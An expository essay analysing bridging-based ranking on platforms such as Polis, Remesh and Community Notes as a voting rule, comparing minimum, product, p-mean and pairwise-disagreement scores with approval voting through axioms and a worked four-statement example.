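# Bridging as a voting rule: its axioms, its objective, and how it compares with approval voting, maximin, consensus, proportional representation and reward modeling

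## What an aggregation rule is and what bridging adds

Bridging ranks statements, posts or proposals by putting first those approved by people who usually disagree with each other. It is best known from Polis and Remesh, two online platforms for public consultation, and from Community Notes, which attaches readers' corrections to posts on the social network X. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, credit Polis with informing national ridesharing policy in Taiwan and note that the United Nations used Remesh for peacebuilding in Libya. The idea has also been applied to AI. The method that Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) used with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* began in an OpenAI programme for public input on AI policy.

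In each of these settings, bridging turns votes into a ranking, which makes it a kind of voting rule. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has well-developed tools for analyzing voting rules, but few people have applied them to bridging. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) reports finding no systematic comparison, on criteria such as proportional representation, between bridging and other ways of selecting opinions. It adds that bridging typically lacks theoretical guarantees. Blair and colleagues set out to supply some of the missing theory, and they start by acknowledging that nobody had yet defined bridging with full rigor.

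### Ballots, profiles and rules

On a ranked ballot, each voter orders the options from best to worst. On an approval ballot, each voter marks every option as approved or not approved, with no limit on the number of approvals and no order among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* treats the approval ballot as a threshold question about which options are good enough. A voter's threshold and ranking are related, but neither determines the other. For example, if two voters have identical rankings, one may approve a single option and the other five.

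The full set of ballots is called the profile. Approval ballots can be laid out as a table with a row for each person and a column for each option, where the entry v(i, x) is 1 if person i approves option x and 0 if not. Polis collects similar data by showing participants one comment at a time and letting them choose agree, disagree or pass. Real tables have many gaps because hardly anyone votes on everything, and the platforms fill these gaps with estimates.

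An aggregation rule is a function that takes a profile and returns a decision, which may be a winner, a ranking or a chosen set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that the rule is the mapping from votes to decisions, not the instructions for computing it. Two procedures that give the same result on every profile therefore implement the same rule. The decision depends only on the profile, so the same ballots must always lead to the same decision.

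Approval voting is the simplest rule for approval ballots. The approval total of x is the sum of v(i, x) over all voters i, and the option with the largest total wins. Majority rule is equally simple with two options, since the one with more votes wins. With three or more, "majority" can mean either that over half the voters rank an option first or that the option beats every rival in a head-to-head count. An option that beats every rival is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century theorist Nicolas de Condorcet. Some profiles have no such winner. Suppose a third of the voters rank x over y over z, a third rank y over z over x, and a third rank z over x over y. Then two-thirds prefer x to y, two-thirds prefer y to z, and two-thirds prefer z to x, so each option loses to one of the others.

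To compare rules, theorists write down axioms. An axiom is a precisely stated property that a rule either has or lacks on all profiles, so one counterexample is enough to show that a rule lacks it. Kenneth May gave the model case in 1952, for a choice between two options. May asked for four things:

- The rule gives an answer on every possible profile (universal domain).
- It treats all voters alike (anonymity).
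- It treats both options alike (neutrality).
- When an option gains votes, the decision never moves against it, and a tie breaks in its favour (positive responsiveness).

May proved that only majority rule meets all four demands, so any other rule must violate at least one. Requiring two-thirds for any change, with the status quo as the default, violates neutrality, and giving some voters more weight violates anonymity. Someone who favours either rule must justify that violation, and sometimes they can. The presumption of innocence, for example, deliberately violates neutrality.

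Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least two voters and at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking meets five conditions that look about as modest as May's. One of them is that the collective order of x and y should depend only on how each voter orders x and y. The theorem doesn't apply to approval voting, which uses a different kind of ballot, but approval voting is still open to criticism. A rule that violates an axiom may still be worth using, depending on which axiom it violates and what it offers in exchange.

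### Where bridging comes from

The name "bridging" comes from a proposal about social media. In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, Ovadya (2022) argued that ranking posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, comments and viewing time, rewards divisive behaviour with attention. Ovadya wanted feeds to favour content that leads to "positive interactions across diverse audiences", including on divisive topics.

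A toy example in the same report shows the intended effect. Three people belong to a green party and two to a blue one. Four of the five have reacted to four posts, and the system must choose what to show the fifth, a green named Igor. Bridging puts first the only post that members of both parties actively liked, which no green wrote, and puts the most divisive post last. Ovadya was writing about feeds, but notes in a footnote that a democratic election also fits the report's definition of a ranking system.

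Bridging was in use before it had a name. Konya and colleagues trace the first implementation to YourView, an Australian policy forum, in 2012. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) explain in *Bridging Systems* that YourView participants earned credibility when credible people who disagreed with them on an issue supported their comments. The forum then reported both the raw percentage in favour of each proposal and a percentage that gave the most weight to the most credible participants.

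### The goal and the stand-in

Ovadya and Thorburn define bridging by its purpose. A system is bridging to the extent that it increases "mutual understanding and trust across divides". They say this leaves room for conflict and does not mean moving everyone to the centre. The definition is wide enough that a feed, a search engine or a skilled human facilitator could meet it. The International Catalan Institute for Peace (ICIP) carries a similarly broad account, in which the term can cover "any method for ranking alternatives" that serves the purpose.

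Nobody can compute from ballots whether a statement builds trust, because that depends on what happens to people after they read it. Two towns could cast identical votes and then react in opposite ways, but an aggregation rule would have to give both the same answer. The goal of building trust is therefore not an aggregation rule, and it makes no sense to ask whether it satisfies anonymity or neutrality. Finding out whether a system meets the goal takes experiments on people. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, directly comparing alternative feed algorithms on several platforms to look for ways to reduce polarization without losing engagement.

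The platforms compute a stand-in for the goal, which Ovadya and Thorburn call diverse approval, meaning that people who would normally disagree approve the same item. They present it as one of several signals, along with surveys that ask users how warmly they feel towards the rival party and classifiers that detect contemptuous language. Konya and colleagues describe diverse approval as the most common way of making the goal measurable. Some authors now leave the goal out of the definition. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) defines bridging as a statement's ability to gain support from two opposing sides.

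Diverse approval can be an aggregation rule, or more exactly a family of them, because it can be computed from votes alone. Remesh takes the lowest group approval rate (the share of a group's members who approve), Polis multiplies the group approval rates together, and Community Notes fits a statistical model to the ratings. All three give each option a bridging score, which rises with the option's approval among people who otherwise disagree and does not depend on the option's content. Blair and colleagues call their approach "deliberately agnostic to semantic content" and acknowledge that, as a result, it cannot distinguish an ideological disagreement from a strategic vote.

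Ranking by the stand-in does not always serve the goal. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of puppy videos, which may please people of every political persuasion without improving political debate. More worryingly, they point out that left and right may share a prejudice against a minority, in which case a statement of that prejudice bridges them. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues, in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, found a less obvious problem using a dataset of 70 million links shared on Facebook. A naive version of bridging could raise the quality of the sources among the top-ranked links, but it could also push down links about controversial topics, where mutual understanding is presumably scarcest.

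The goal combines outcomes that can move in opposite directions. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention reduced animosity between partisans but increased their support for partisan violence. Whether that counts as progress depends on values, so a better way of counting votes would not settle it.

Diverse approval is still a valid voting rule despite these gaps, just as an election method can be valid even if it produces a bad government. But a proof that some bridging score treats voters alike, or protects minorities, only covers how votes are counted. It does not show whether the winning statements later build trust.

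### The four-statement example

A small invented profile makes the rules easier to compare. One hundred people vote on four statements, A, B, C and D. Sixty of them belong to group one, and all sixty rank the statements A, C, B, D. The other forty belong to group two, and all forty rank them D, B, C, A, which is exactly the reverse. Each person also casts an approval ballot:

| Group | People | Ranking, best to worst | Statements they approve |
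|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24 | A, C, B, D | A, C, B, D |
| One | 9 | A, C, B, D | A, C, B |
| One | 21 | A, C, B, D | A, C |
| One | 6 | A, C, B, D | A |
| Two | 12 | D, B, C, A | D, B, C |
| Two | 10 | D, B, C, A | D, B |
| Two | 10 | D, B, C, A | D |
| Two | 8 | D, B, C, A | none |

Everyone's approvals fit their ranking. Each person starts at the top, approves down to some point and stops, and the members of a group differ only in where they stop. Adding up the ballots gives these approvals:

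| Statement | Group one (60 people) | Group two (40 people) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 33 | 22 | 55 |
| C | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| D | 24 | 32 | 56 |

C wins under approval voting, with 66 approvals to A's 60. Majority rule picks A, which 60 of the 100 voters rank first. A is also the Condorcet winner, beating each of the other three statements by 60 to 40. Because the two groups' rankings are mirror images, the statement group one prefers wins every head-to-head contest by that same margin, so the majority's collective ranking is group one's ranking. The 40 people in group two could reorder their ballots in any way without changing it. Defining "majority" as approval by more than half the voters doesn't single out a winner either, since all four statements have that much approval.

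C overtakes A because of where people set their thresholds. Most of group one approves C along with A, and twelve people in group two approve C while none approve A. With the same rankings but different thresholds, any of the four statements could win. If group one approved only A and group two only D, A would win 60 to 40. If group one approved A, C and B while group two approved D and B, B would win with all 100 approvals. If group one approved everything and group two only D, D would win with all 100. Theorists have argued for decades over whether this flexibility is a strength or a weakness of approval voting.

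The approval count doesn't depend on how each total splits between the groups. C's 66 approvals consist of 54 from group one and 12 from group two, but 26 and 40 would give the same total. An approval total comes from one column of the table of ballots, while a bridging score also needs a record of who usually disagrees with whom. That record can come from labels assigned in advance, such as nationality, or from the other columns, because people's votes on everything else show who tends to side with whom.

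Blair and colleagues group the resulting demands under two headings, approval and pluralism. Approval means that a statement is more bridging than another if it has all of the other's approvers and more. Pluralism means that, of two statements with equally many approvers, the one whose approvers disagree more on other matters is more bridging. Approval voting meets the first demand but can't meet the second, because it only counts approvers.

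Every rule below, including bridging, is applied to the same 100 people with the same rankings and ballots. B and D are worth comparing because their totals are almost equal, at 55 and 56 approvals, but are split differently between the groups. B gets 33 approvals from group one and 22 from group two, while D gets 24 and 32. Because the groups differ in size, it isn't obvious from these counts which statement has the more evenly spread support.

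## Bridging over fixed groups: the minimum and the product of approval rates

B has 33 approvals from the group of sixty and 22 from the group of forty, which is 55% of each. D has the approval of 40% of group one and 80% of group two. Whether B or D bridges the groups better depends on how a rule combines the two percentages, and Remesh and Polis combine them differently.

### The two rules

Both rules assume that voters are divided into groups that stay the same for every statement. Here a(x, G) is the group approval rate of statement x in group G.

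The minimum rule scores a statement by the lowest of these rates:

score(x) = the minimum, over all groups G, of a(x, G)

Konya and colleagues call this score max-min agreement. On Remesh, participants give demographic details when they join, so the platform can calculate each group's approval rate for every statement from actual and estimated votes. In the peacebuilding project, the organizers kept the statements whose lowest group approval rate passed a threshold. A language model then merged and reworded those statements, and in the final vote at least 84% of participants on each side supported every collective statement.

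The product rule multiplies the rates together:

score(x) = the product, over all groups G, of a(x, G)

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) call this group-aware consensus in *Polis*. To correct for groups that have cast few votes, Polis estimates each rate as (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2), which gives 1/2 when nobody in the group has voted and 2/3, rather than 100%, after a single agreement. In the four-statement example, the correction lowers D from 0.320 to 0.317 and B from 0.3025 to 0.300, and raises A slightly above zero. The order stays the same, so the uncorrected rates are sufficient here.

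With two groups, the product is the chance that two people, one drawn at random from each group, both approve a candidate. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 ways to pair a member of group one with a member of group two. Both people approve D in 24 × 32 = 768 of those pairs, or 32%, and B in 33 × 22 = 726, or 30.25%.

| Statement | Rate in group one | Rate in group two | Minimum | Product | Size-weighted mean | Size-weighted geometric mean |
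|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.3025 | 0.55 | 0.550 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.580 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.528 |

The minimum rule picks B and the product rule picks D. The last two columns are averages that weight group one by 0.6 and group two by 0.4, and C ranks first in both.

### Groups in place of people

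In economics, a social welfare function is a formula that combines numbers for each person's well-being into one number for the whole society. Blair and colleagues interpret one family of bridging scores as social welfare functions, treating each group as a person whose well-being is its approval rate. Under this interpretation, each column of the table corresponds to a familiar view about how to share out benefits.

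The size-weighted mean is the utilitarian view, which counts every approval equally. For C it gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, the share of all 100 voters who approve of C. Weighting each group's rate by its size cancels the division by size, so this rule is approval voting and the grouping doesn't affect the result.

Ranking statements by their minimum approval rate applies maximin to groups. Maximin is the principle, usually associated with John Rawls, of making the worst-off as well off as possible. A gain for the group with the higher rate can't make up for any loss to the group with the lower rate, or even break a tie. A statement approved by all of group one and 22 people in group two would score 0.55, the same as B, although 27 more people approve it.

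The product comes from the theory of bargaining, which Kıbrıs (2008) traces to a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash. Nash considered parties who must agree on a deal or go without one. His solution is the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains over having no deal. If zero approval stands for "no deal", the product rule is Nash's solution with groups as the bargainers. If any group gains nothing, the product is zero, which is why A scores zero. Otherwise, a large enough proportional gain for one group outweighs a proportional loss for the other. Going from B to D multiplies group two's rate by about 1.45 and group one's by about 0.73. The product of these factors is slightly more than 1, so D wins.

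The ranking given by Nash's product also doesn't depend on the units used to measure each party's gains, because changing one party's units multiplies every deal's score by the same factor. This matters for Polis because switching from approval rates to head counts is such a change of units, and multiplies every score by 60 × 40. The product rule therefore gives the same ranking from percentages as from raw counts, and group sizes have no influence on it. Under the minimum rule, however, switching to raw counts would make D win, with a lowest count of 24 against B's 22.

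Size can be brought back in through exponents. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, characterize a family of bargaining solutions in which a group's power is proportional to its size raised to a constant, alpha, of zero or more. Suppose these powers become the exponents on the approval rates. With alpha at 0, every group has equal power and the result is the plain product. With alpha at 1, power is proportional to size, and after rescaling the exponents to sum to 1 the score is the size-weighted geometric mean:

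score(x) = a(x, group one)^0.6 × a(x, group two)^0.4

D wins at alpha = 0, C wins at alpha = 1, and B narrowly wins at alpha = 1/2, with 0.550 against 0.549 for C and 0.546 for D. Choosing among these values is a political question about how much bargaining power sixty people should have against forty, and all three are defensible.

The size-weighted mean, the size-weighted geometric mean and the minimum all belong to the p-mean family that Blair and colleagues use. For two groups with population shares w and 1 − w, the p-mean of rates a₁ and a₂ is

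(w·a₁^p + (1 − w)·a₂^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary weighted mean, and the limit at p = 0 is the geometric mean. As p falls towards minus infinity, the lower rate counts for more, and in the limit the mean equals the lower rate. In the example, C leads at p = 1 and p = 0, but at p = −1 B leads with 0.55, against 0.50 for both C and D. D never comes first for p ≤ 1. The plain product is outside this family because it has no size weights, which is the only reason D can win under it.

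### Equal rates or equal numbers

Blair and colleagues use a simple case to isolate the disagreement between Remesh and Polis. There are 100 voters, 70 in one group and 30 in the other, and 60 of the 100 approve a statement. The question is which split of those 60 approvers between the groups gives the highest score.

Under the minimum rule, the best split of 60 approvers is 42 from the large group of 70 and 18 from the small group of 30, which makes both approval rates 0.6. Any other split pushes one of the rates below 0.6. The product rule gives this split a score of 0.36, but it gives a higher score, about 0.43, to a split with 30 approvers from each group, where the rates are 3/7 and 1.

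Starting from 42 and 18, trading one approver in the large group for one in the small group lowers the large group's rate by 1/70, or 1.4 percentage points, and raises the small group's by 1/30, or 3.3 points. The product rises to 0.371. Further trades keep raising it until the two head counts are equal. Counting pairs with one approver from each group gives the same answer, because 42 × 18 is 756 and 30 × 30 is 900.

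Blair and colleagues call the first ideal proportionality and the second connectivity, because they see a statement as "connecting" each pair of its approvers from different groups. B fits proportionality perfectly. D, with 24 and 32 approvers, is closer to equal numbers than B, with 33 and 22. D also has one more approver in total, but that doesn't explain its higher score by itself, since 56 approvers spread at equal rates would score only 0.56 × 0.56 = 0.3136, less than D's 0.32.

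In the 70/30 case, connectivity seems an odd account of common ground. The product rule ranks a statement with 60% support in both groups below one that forty of the seventy people in the large group don't approve. D has the same weakness, since most of group one doesn't approve it. Connectivity makes more sense when the aim is to find a shared starting point for discussion among many people on opposite sides, because the number of cross-group pairs then matters in itself. When a joint demand is issued in the name of both groups, I think equal approval rates matter too much to give up.

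### Dividing the groups further

Both rules need someone to fix the groups first, and that choice can matter more than the choice between minimum and product. If everyone belongs to a single group, the only rate is the share of all voters who approve, so both rules reduce to approval voting. If each person is a group of one, every rate is 1 or 0, so under both rules a statement scores 1 if all 100 people approve it and 0 otherwise. All four statements fail this test of unanimity.

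Between those extremes, dividing a group can lower a statement's minimum score but never raise it. The whole group's approval rate is the average of its parts' rates, weighted by their sizes, so at least one part has a rate no higher than the whole group's.

Suppose the organizers of the four-statement vote divide group two by age, and the 22 people who approve B are the younger members and the other 18 are the older ones. B's approval rate among the older members is zero, so its minimum score is also zero. D is approved by 24 of the 60 people in group one, all 22 of the younger members and 10 of the 18 older ones, so its lowest rate is still 0.40. The minimum rule now picks D, even though nobody has changed their vote.

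Konya and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. They warn that when the groups include many demographic segments, such as age, gender and religiosity, a statement that bridges the main divide can be dropped because of low agreement in one segment. That low figure may be wrong, since software predicted many of the votes. They therefore made a second list of statements with the Community Notes method, which needs no labels, and kept every statement on either list. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* similarly warns that under maximin, one very disadvantaged group can dominate the objective at the expense of overall quality. It instead uses the median group to measure how well a selection represents political groups, but still uses the lowest group rate to measure consensus.

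Dividing a group never raises the product either, but it can lower the product even when the new groups have identical opinions. Suppose we divide group one into three groups of twenty, each with the same mix of ballots: eight people who approve everything, three who approve A, B and C, seven who approve A and C, and two who approve only A. The minimum scores don't change, because each new group has the same approval rates as the original. But the product now includes group one's rate three times, so C scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.219, B scores 0.092 and D scores 0.051. This moves C from third place to first.

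Dividing group two as well, into two identical groups of twenty, gives five groups of equal size. The product of their approval rates is group one's rate cubed times group two's rate squared, and the fifth root of that product is the size-weighted geometric mean of the two original rates. Weighting by size therefore removes the advantage that a group gains under the plain product by splitting into like-minded parts.

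### The people inside each group

Maximin over groups is much weaker than maximin over individuals. On approval ballots, anyone who doesn't approve the winner is worst off, so maximin over individuals is again the unanimity test. Eight people in group two approve nothing, so no statement in the example passes. With rankings, one could instead choose the statement whose lowest position on any ballot is highest. B and C then tie, because neither falls below third, while A and D each come last on at least one ballot. Neither version gives B the clear win it has under maximin over groups.

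Small and colleagues say that multiplying across groups helps protect against "tyranny of the majority". However, it protects only the groups included in the formula. B leaves 45 people without a statement they approve, 27 in group one and 18 in group two, which is more people than group two contains. If those 45 were all the participants from the countryside, and the organizers had grouped people by where they live, B would score zero under both rules. With the original groups, B scores the same whether or not the 45 have anything in common.

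The same gap appears over a series of decisions. If a group's approval rate is 0.6 each time, the same 40 per cent of its members might lose every decision, or a different 40 per cent might lose each one. The minimum and the product use only approval rates, so neither distinguishes a permanent minority within the group from losses spread among its members.

### Who draws the groups

Remesh projects usually group people by what they say about themselves. Konya and colleagues worked with Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and they give two practical reasons for using fixed sides. Participants distrusted each other and needed to know that the other side could not tilt the result. The organizers also expected unequal numbers from each side and didn't want to turn people away to even them out. Under the minimum rule, a side that sends three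 times as many people gets no extra weight as long as its approval rate stays the same.

In *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024) expect self-identification to produce accurate data, but they list privacy, transparency and misuse among its problems. A database of users' religion or politics could be used to harm them. The groups can also fail to reflect the disagreement that matters. If organizers sorted the 100 voters in the example by a trait unrelated to their opinions, each group's approval rates would be close to those of the whole population. The minimum and the product would then both tend to pick C, the approval winner, without bridging the voters' actual disagreement.

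Polis derives its groups from the votes. The software codes agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that comment, and drops participants who voted on fewer than seven comments. It then places the remaining participants on a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, which summarizes many columns of data in a few. A clustering method sorts nearby participants into two to five groups, choosing the number that best separates them. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes these groups as sets of participants who tend to agree with each other.

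Taiwan's consultation on Uber shows the appeal of finding groups from votes. The facilitators invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the general public. After filtering, 1,238 participants and 98 comments remained, and the votes produced two groups, one for Uber and one against. Nobody had to decide beforehand which side a passenger belonged to. Nearly everyone still agreed on some comments, including one asking the government to use Uber's challenge to improve taxis. Small and colleagues see this approach as part of a wider aim to shift the power to set the agenda from organizers to participants.

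But the people who run it keep some of that power. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations and found that the organizers had written a median of 23 statements before voting began. They can also reject participants' statements, which the software then leaves out of the clustering. Both choices affect which disagreements the map can show.

The groups also depend on choices made by the software's designers. Polis never chooses fewer than two groups, so it splits even a population with no real divide. Each update of the map also starts from the previous one, which makes the final groups depend on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recomputed the number of groups from the final votes alone, it matched the reported number in 70 of 112 conversations. In 33 of the other 42, the recomputed number was higher. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recomputed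 numbers are better, but was unable to recover the reported groups from the data that Polis publishes. That is a serious drawback for participants who need to check that nobody has skewed the result, like those in the peacebuilding project.

How much unstable groups matter depends on how much they affect the scores. Blair and colleagues tested this on approval ballots from French presidential elections, using their own version of the Polis method that clusters the voters once. In the 2007 data, it ranked François Bayrou, a centrist whom 47% of voters approved, 11th of 12 candidates because the clusters it found gave him a low product of approval rates. They then hid some of the votes, imitating how Polis chooses which comments to show. When few votes remained, the new rankings were negatively correlated with those from the full ballots. In the median public Polis dataset, participants have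 cast only 15.5% of the possible votes.

These results are stronger evidence against Polis-style clustering than against learning groups from votes in general. Grouping people by stated identity avoids the instability and suits a conflict whose sides everyone already recognizes, but it is a poor fit for a new question such as ridesharing, where the sides emerge only as people vote. Blair and colleagues object that both methods rely on a single division of the population. People may divide one way over wages and another over policing. If the fixed groups follow the divide over wages, a statement that brings together opponents on policing gets no credit for doing so.

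## Bridging without fixed groups: scores built from every split in the votes

Blair and colleagues use every statement to divide the voters, rather than relying on a single division of the population. Each statement y splits the voters into those who approve y and everyone else. A statement x bridges that split if many people on both sides approve x. The overall score of x averages how well it bridges each split, so a statement scores higher for uniting opponents on a secondary issue as well as on the main one.

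### The mean-split score

Three numbers describe how x fares on the split made by y:

- w, the share of all voters who approve y
- a₁, the share of y's approvers who approve x
- a₂, the share of the other voters who approve x

A function b, which Blair and colleagues call a split evaluator, turns these into a number between 0 and 1. With m statements in all, the mean-split score is

score(x) = (1/m) × the sum, over every statement y, of b(a₁, a₂; w)

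Any bridging rule for two groups can serve as b. In the four-statement example, D splits the people into 56 who approve it and 44 who don't. C is approved by 36 of the 56 (64%) and 30 of the 44 (68%), so if b is the minimum of the two rates, C scores 0.64 on this split. On the split made by A, whose approvers are exactly group one, C's rates are 90% and 30%, so C scores 0.30.

The average includes x's own split, where everyone on one side approves x and nobody on the other side does, so the minimum and the product are both zero. Including this split lowers every statement's score by the same proportion and doesn't affect the ranking.

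### Why an average

Averaging may look arbitrary, but Blair and colleagues prove that three axioms force it:

- **Election additivity.** If the same people vote on two lists of statements, x's score on the combined list is the average of its scores on the two lists, weighted by their lengths.
- **Anonymity.** Exchanging whole ballots between voters changes no score.
- **Homogeneity.** Replacing every voter with the same number of identical copies changes no score.

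A bridging score satisfies all three properties if and only if it is a mean-split score. Every mean-split score clearly has these properties. To prove the converse, we first use additivity to divide a list of m statements into m lists of one. The score of x must then be the average of its scores against single statements.

By anonymity, x's score against y can depend only on how many people approve both statements, only x, only y, and neither, because two cases with the same four counts differ only in who the people are. By homogeneity, the score depends only on the four shares. Suppose one electorate has 10 people, another has 15, and the four shares match. Replacing each person in the first electorate with 15 copies and each person in the second with 10 copies produces two electorates of 150 with identical counts, and therefore equal scores. Copying doesn't change either score, so the original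 scores were equal too. The four shares can be calculated from w, a₁ and a₂ (for example, the share who approve both statements is w × a₁). The score against y is therefore a function of those three numbers, which is the definition of a split evaluator.

Anonymity and homogeneity are mild, and most common voting rules satisfy them. The result depends mostly on additivity, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Additivity means the credit x gets on one split can't depend on any other split. That excludes a score based on x's worst split, because the worst result on a combined list is not the average of the worst results on its parts. It also excludes Polis's method, which uses all the statements together to find its clusters. One reason to reject additivity is the view that a statement isn't common ground if it fails badly across even one important divide.

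### Counting disagreements among approvers

The theorem leaves the choice of b open. Polis's product, a₁ × a₂, is an obvious candidate, but it ignores the sizes of the two sides. This wasn't a problem with fixed groups, but here the sizes change from split to split.

Blair and colleagues illustrate the problem with a statement that has 30 approvers on each side of a split among 100 voters. If the sides have 70 and 30 people, the product is about 0.43, as before. If they have 50 each, it is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The product differs only because the 40 people who don't approve are all on the larger side in the first case and evenly divided in the second.

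Their alternative, the pairwise disagreement score, uses

b(a₁, a₂; w) = 4w(1 − w) × a₁ × a₂

which gives 0.36 in both cases. The 4 makes the highest possible value 1, which requires an even split and unanimous approval. A split of 90 people against 10 gets a weight of 0.36, and a split of 99 against one gets about 0.04.

The name comes from a second way of calculating the same score. In the formula, w × a₁ is the share of all voters who approve both x and y, and (1 − w) × a₂ is the share who approve x but not y. Multiplying the two shares, and then multiplying by n² for n voters, gives the number of pairs of x's approvers who disagree about y. Adding this up over every y counts each pair once for every statement on which the two people disagree. The sum can equally be taken pair by pair:

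score(x) = (4/n²) × the sum, over all pairs of x's approvers, of the share of statements on which the pair disagrees

This version of the formula shows how the score balances approval and pluralism. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of approvers, so the score is proportional to the average disagreement among x's approvers times the square of x's approval rate. A statement with 30% approval scores the same as one with 40% approval only if its approvers disagree with each other about 1.8 times as much.

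### The axioms behind pairwise disagreement

Blair and colleagues show that three axioms determine this evaluator up to a constant multiple. On any split, it must rank statements in the same order as Polis's product. When the two sides have equal approval rates, multiplying both rates by λ must multiply the score by λ². The score must not depend on how the people who don't approve x are divided between the sides, which they call independence of disapproving voters.

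To agree with Polis's ranking, b must depend only on a₁ × a₂ for a given w. By the rule about λ, b must then equal g(w) × a₁ × a₂ for some function g. Let s₁ be the share of all voters who approve x and are on y's side, and s₂ the share who approve x and are on the other side. Since a₁ = s₁/w and a₂ = s₂/(1 − w), the score is g(w)/(w(1 − w)) × s₁ × s₂. Independence requires this to stay the same when w changes and s₁ and s₂ don't, so g(w) must be a constant times w(1 − w).

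Another characterization uses two requirements in place of agreement with Polis's ranking. A statement that has no approvers on one side must score zero, and moving an approver from the side with more to the side with fewer must raise the score in proportion to the gap between them. The second requirement adapts the Pigou–Dalton principle, which economists use to judge whether a transfer of income reduces inequality.

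The choice of λ² is harder to defend. If half as many people on each side approve a statement, its score could reasonably fall to a half or to a quarter, and the idea of bridging doesn't settle which. Blair and colleagues call the two options equally natural. Choosing a half gives a variant, harmonic pairwise disagreement, which equals the original score divided by x's approval rate. In the four-statement example, this moves D just ahead of A, by 0.348 to 0.347.

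### Does it matter who disapproves?

Independence of disapproving voters, the least obvious of the axioms, means that x's score depends only on the ballots of voters who approve x. In the four-statement example, none of the 40 people in group two approves A. A's pairwise disagreement score would therefore stay at 0.208 however they voted on B, C and D, whether they agreed with group one on all three or disagreed on all three.

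Blair and colleagues ignore how the opposition is distributed, and present the axiom as a way to avoid taking sides in an unresolved dispute. If approval from a varied group is worth more, then perhaps opposition from a varied group should also count for more. But some work on veto power treats a large, like-minded group of dissatisfied people as the more serious problem, and gives such groups the power to block proposals.

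Ignoring whether objectors form a bloc implies that 40 scattered objectors and a solid bloc of 40 should have the same effect on a statement's score. That may be acceptable if the statement is a shared starting point for discussion, but if it is a joint demand by two sides of a conflict, a bloc's rejection surely matters. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) instead offers guarantees to every subset of voters. It uses the proportional veto core, the set of options that no coalition can block when blocking power grows with size.

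### The p-mean scores

A different family of evaluators keeps Remesh's ideal of equal approval rates. For each split, it treats y's approvers and everyone else as the two groups and applies the p-mean from the previous section to their approval rates, with p no greater than 1. The mean-split score is approval voting at p = 1 and the mean-split minimum at p = minus infinity. Lowering p gives more weight to even approval relative to total approval.

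Blair and colleagues show that three axioms characterize the family, again up to a constant multiple. First, the evaluator must convert each side's approval rate with the same continuous function, average the results, weighted by the sides' sizes, and convert that average into a score. Second, multiplying both rates by λ must multiply the score by λ. Third, for a given total number of approvers, no division of them between the sides may score higher than the one that gives both sides equal rates.

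When both sides have the same rate a, the scaling axiom makes the score a constant multiple of a. The final conversion must therefore undo the first one, which makes the evaluator a generalized mean. By a classical theorem, the p-means are the only generalized means that scale this way. The last axiom rules out p above 1. For instance, with two equal sides and p = 2, rates of 1 and 0 would score 0.71, while rates of one half on each side would score only 0.5.

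The minimum is the only evaluator that ranks statements as Remesh does on any given split and gives a score of a when both rates equal a. However, it ignores how lopsided a split is. Suppose only one person in 100 approves some fringe statement y. If that person doesn't approve x, then x scores zero on the split, even if the other 99 all approve x. Pairwise disagreement also gives x zero there, but its score on that split can never exceed 0.04. Under the minimum, one person's vote can lower x's score on that split by almost a full point, and every fringe statement on the list creates another such split.

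### Why B comes last

B won under the minimum rule with fixed groups because 55% of each group approve it. When the minimum is averaged over all four splits, B finishes last:

| Statement | Split by A | Split by B | Split by C | Split by D | Mean-split minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.600 | 0.176 | 0.429 | 0.301 |
| B | 0.550 | 0 | 0.294 | 0.205 | 0.262 |
| C | 0.300 | 0.467 | 0 | 0.643 | 0.352 |
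| D | 0.400 | 0.222 | 0.545 | 0 | 0.292 |

B still leads on the split made by A, which separates the two groups, but it does worse on the splits made by C and D. People in group one approve B only if they also approve A and C, and people in group two approve it only if they also approve D, so B's approvers are mostly people who approve a lot of things. Of its 55 approvers, 45 also approve C and 46 also approve D. Among the 44 people who don't approve D, only nine approve B, which gives the 0.205 in the table.

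Pairwise disagreement puts the statements in the same order, and counting pairs shows where the scores come from. With four statements and 100 voters, the score is the total number of disagreements among a statement's approvers, divided by 10,000:

| Statement | Disagreements between people in different groups | Disagreements between people in the same group | Pairwise disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
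| A | 0 | 2,079 | 0.208 |
| B | 1,254 | 336 | 0.159 |
| C | 1,260 | 1,413 | 0.267 |
| D | 1,488 | 460 | 0.195 |

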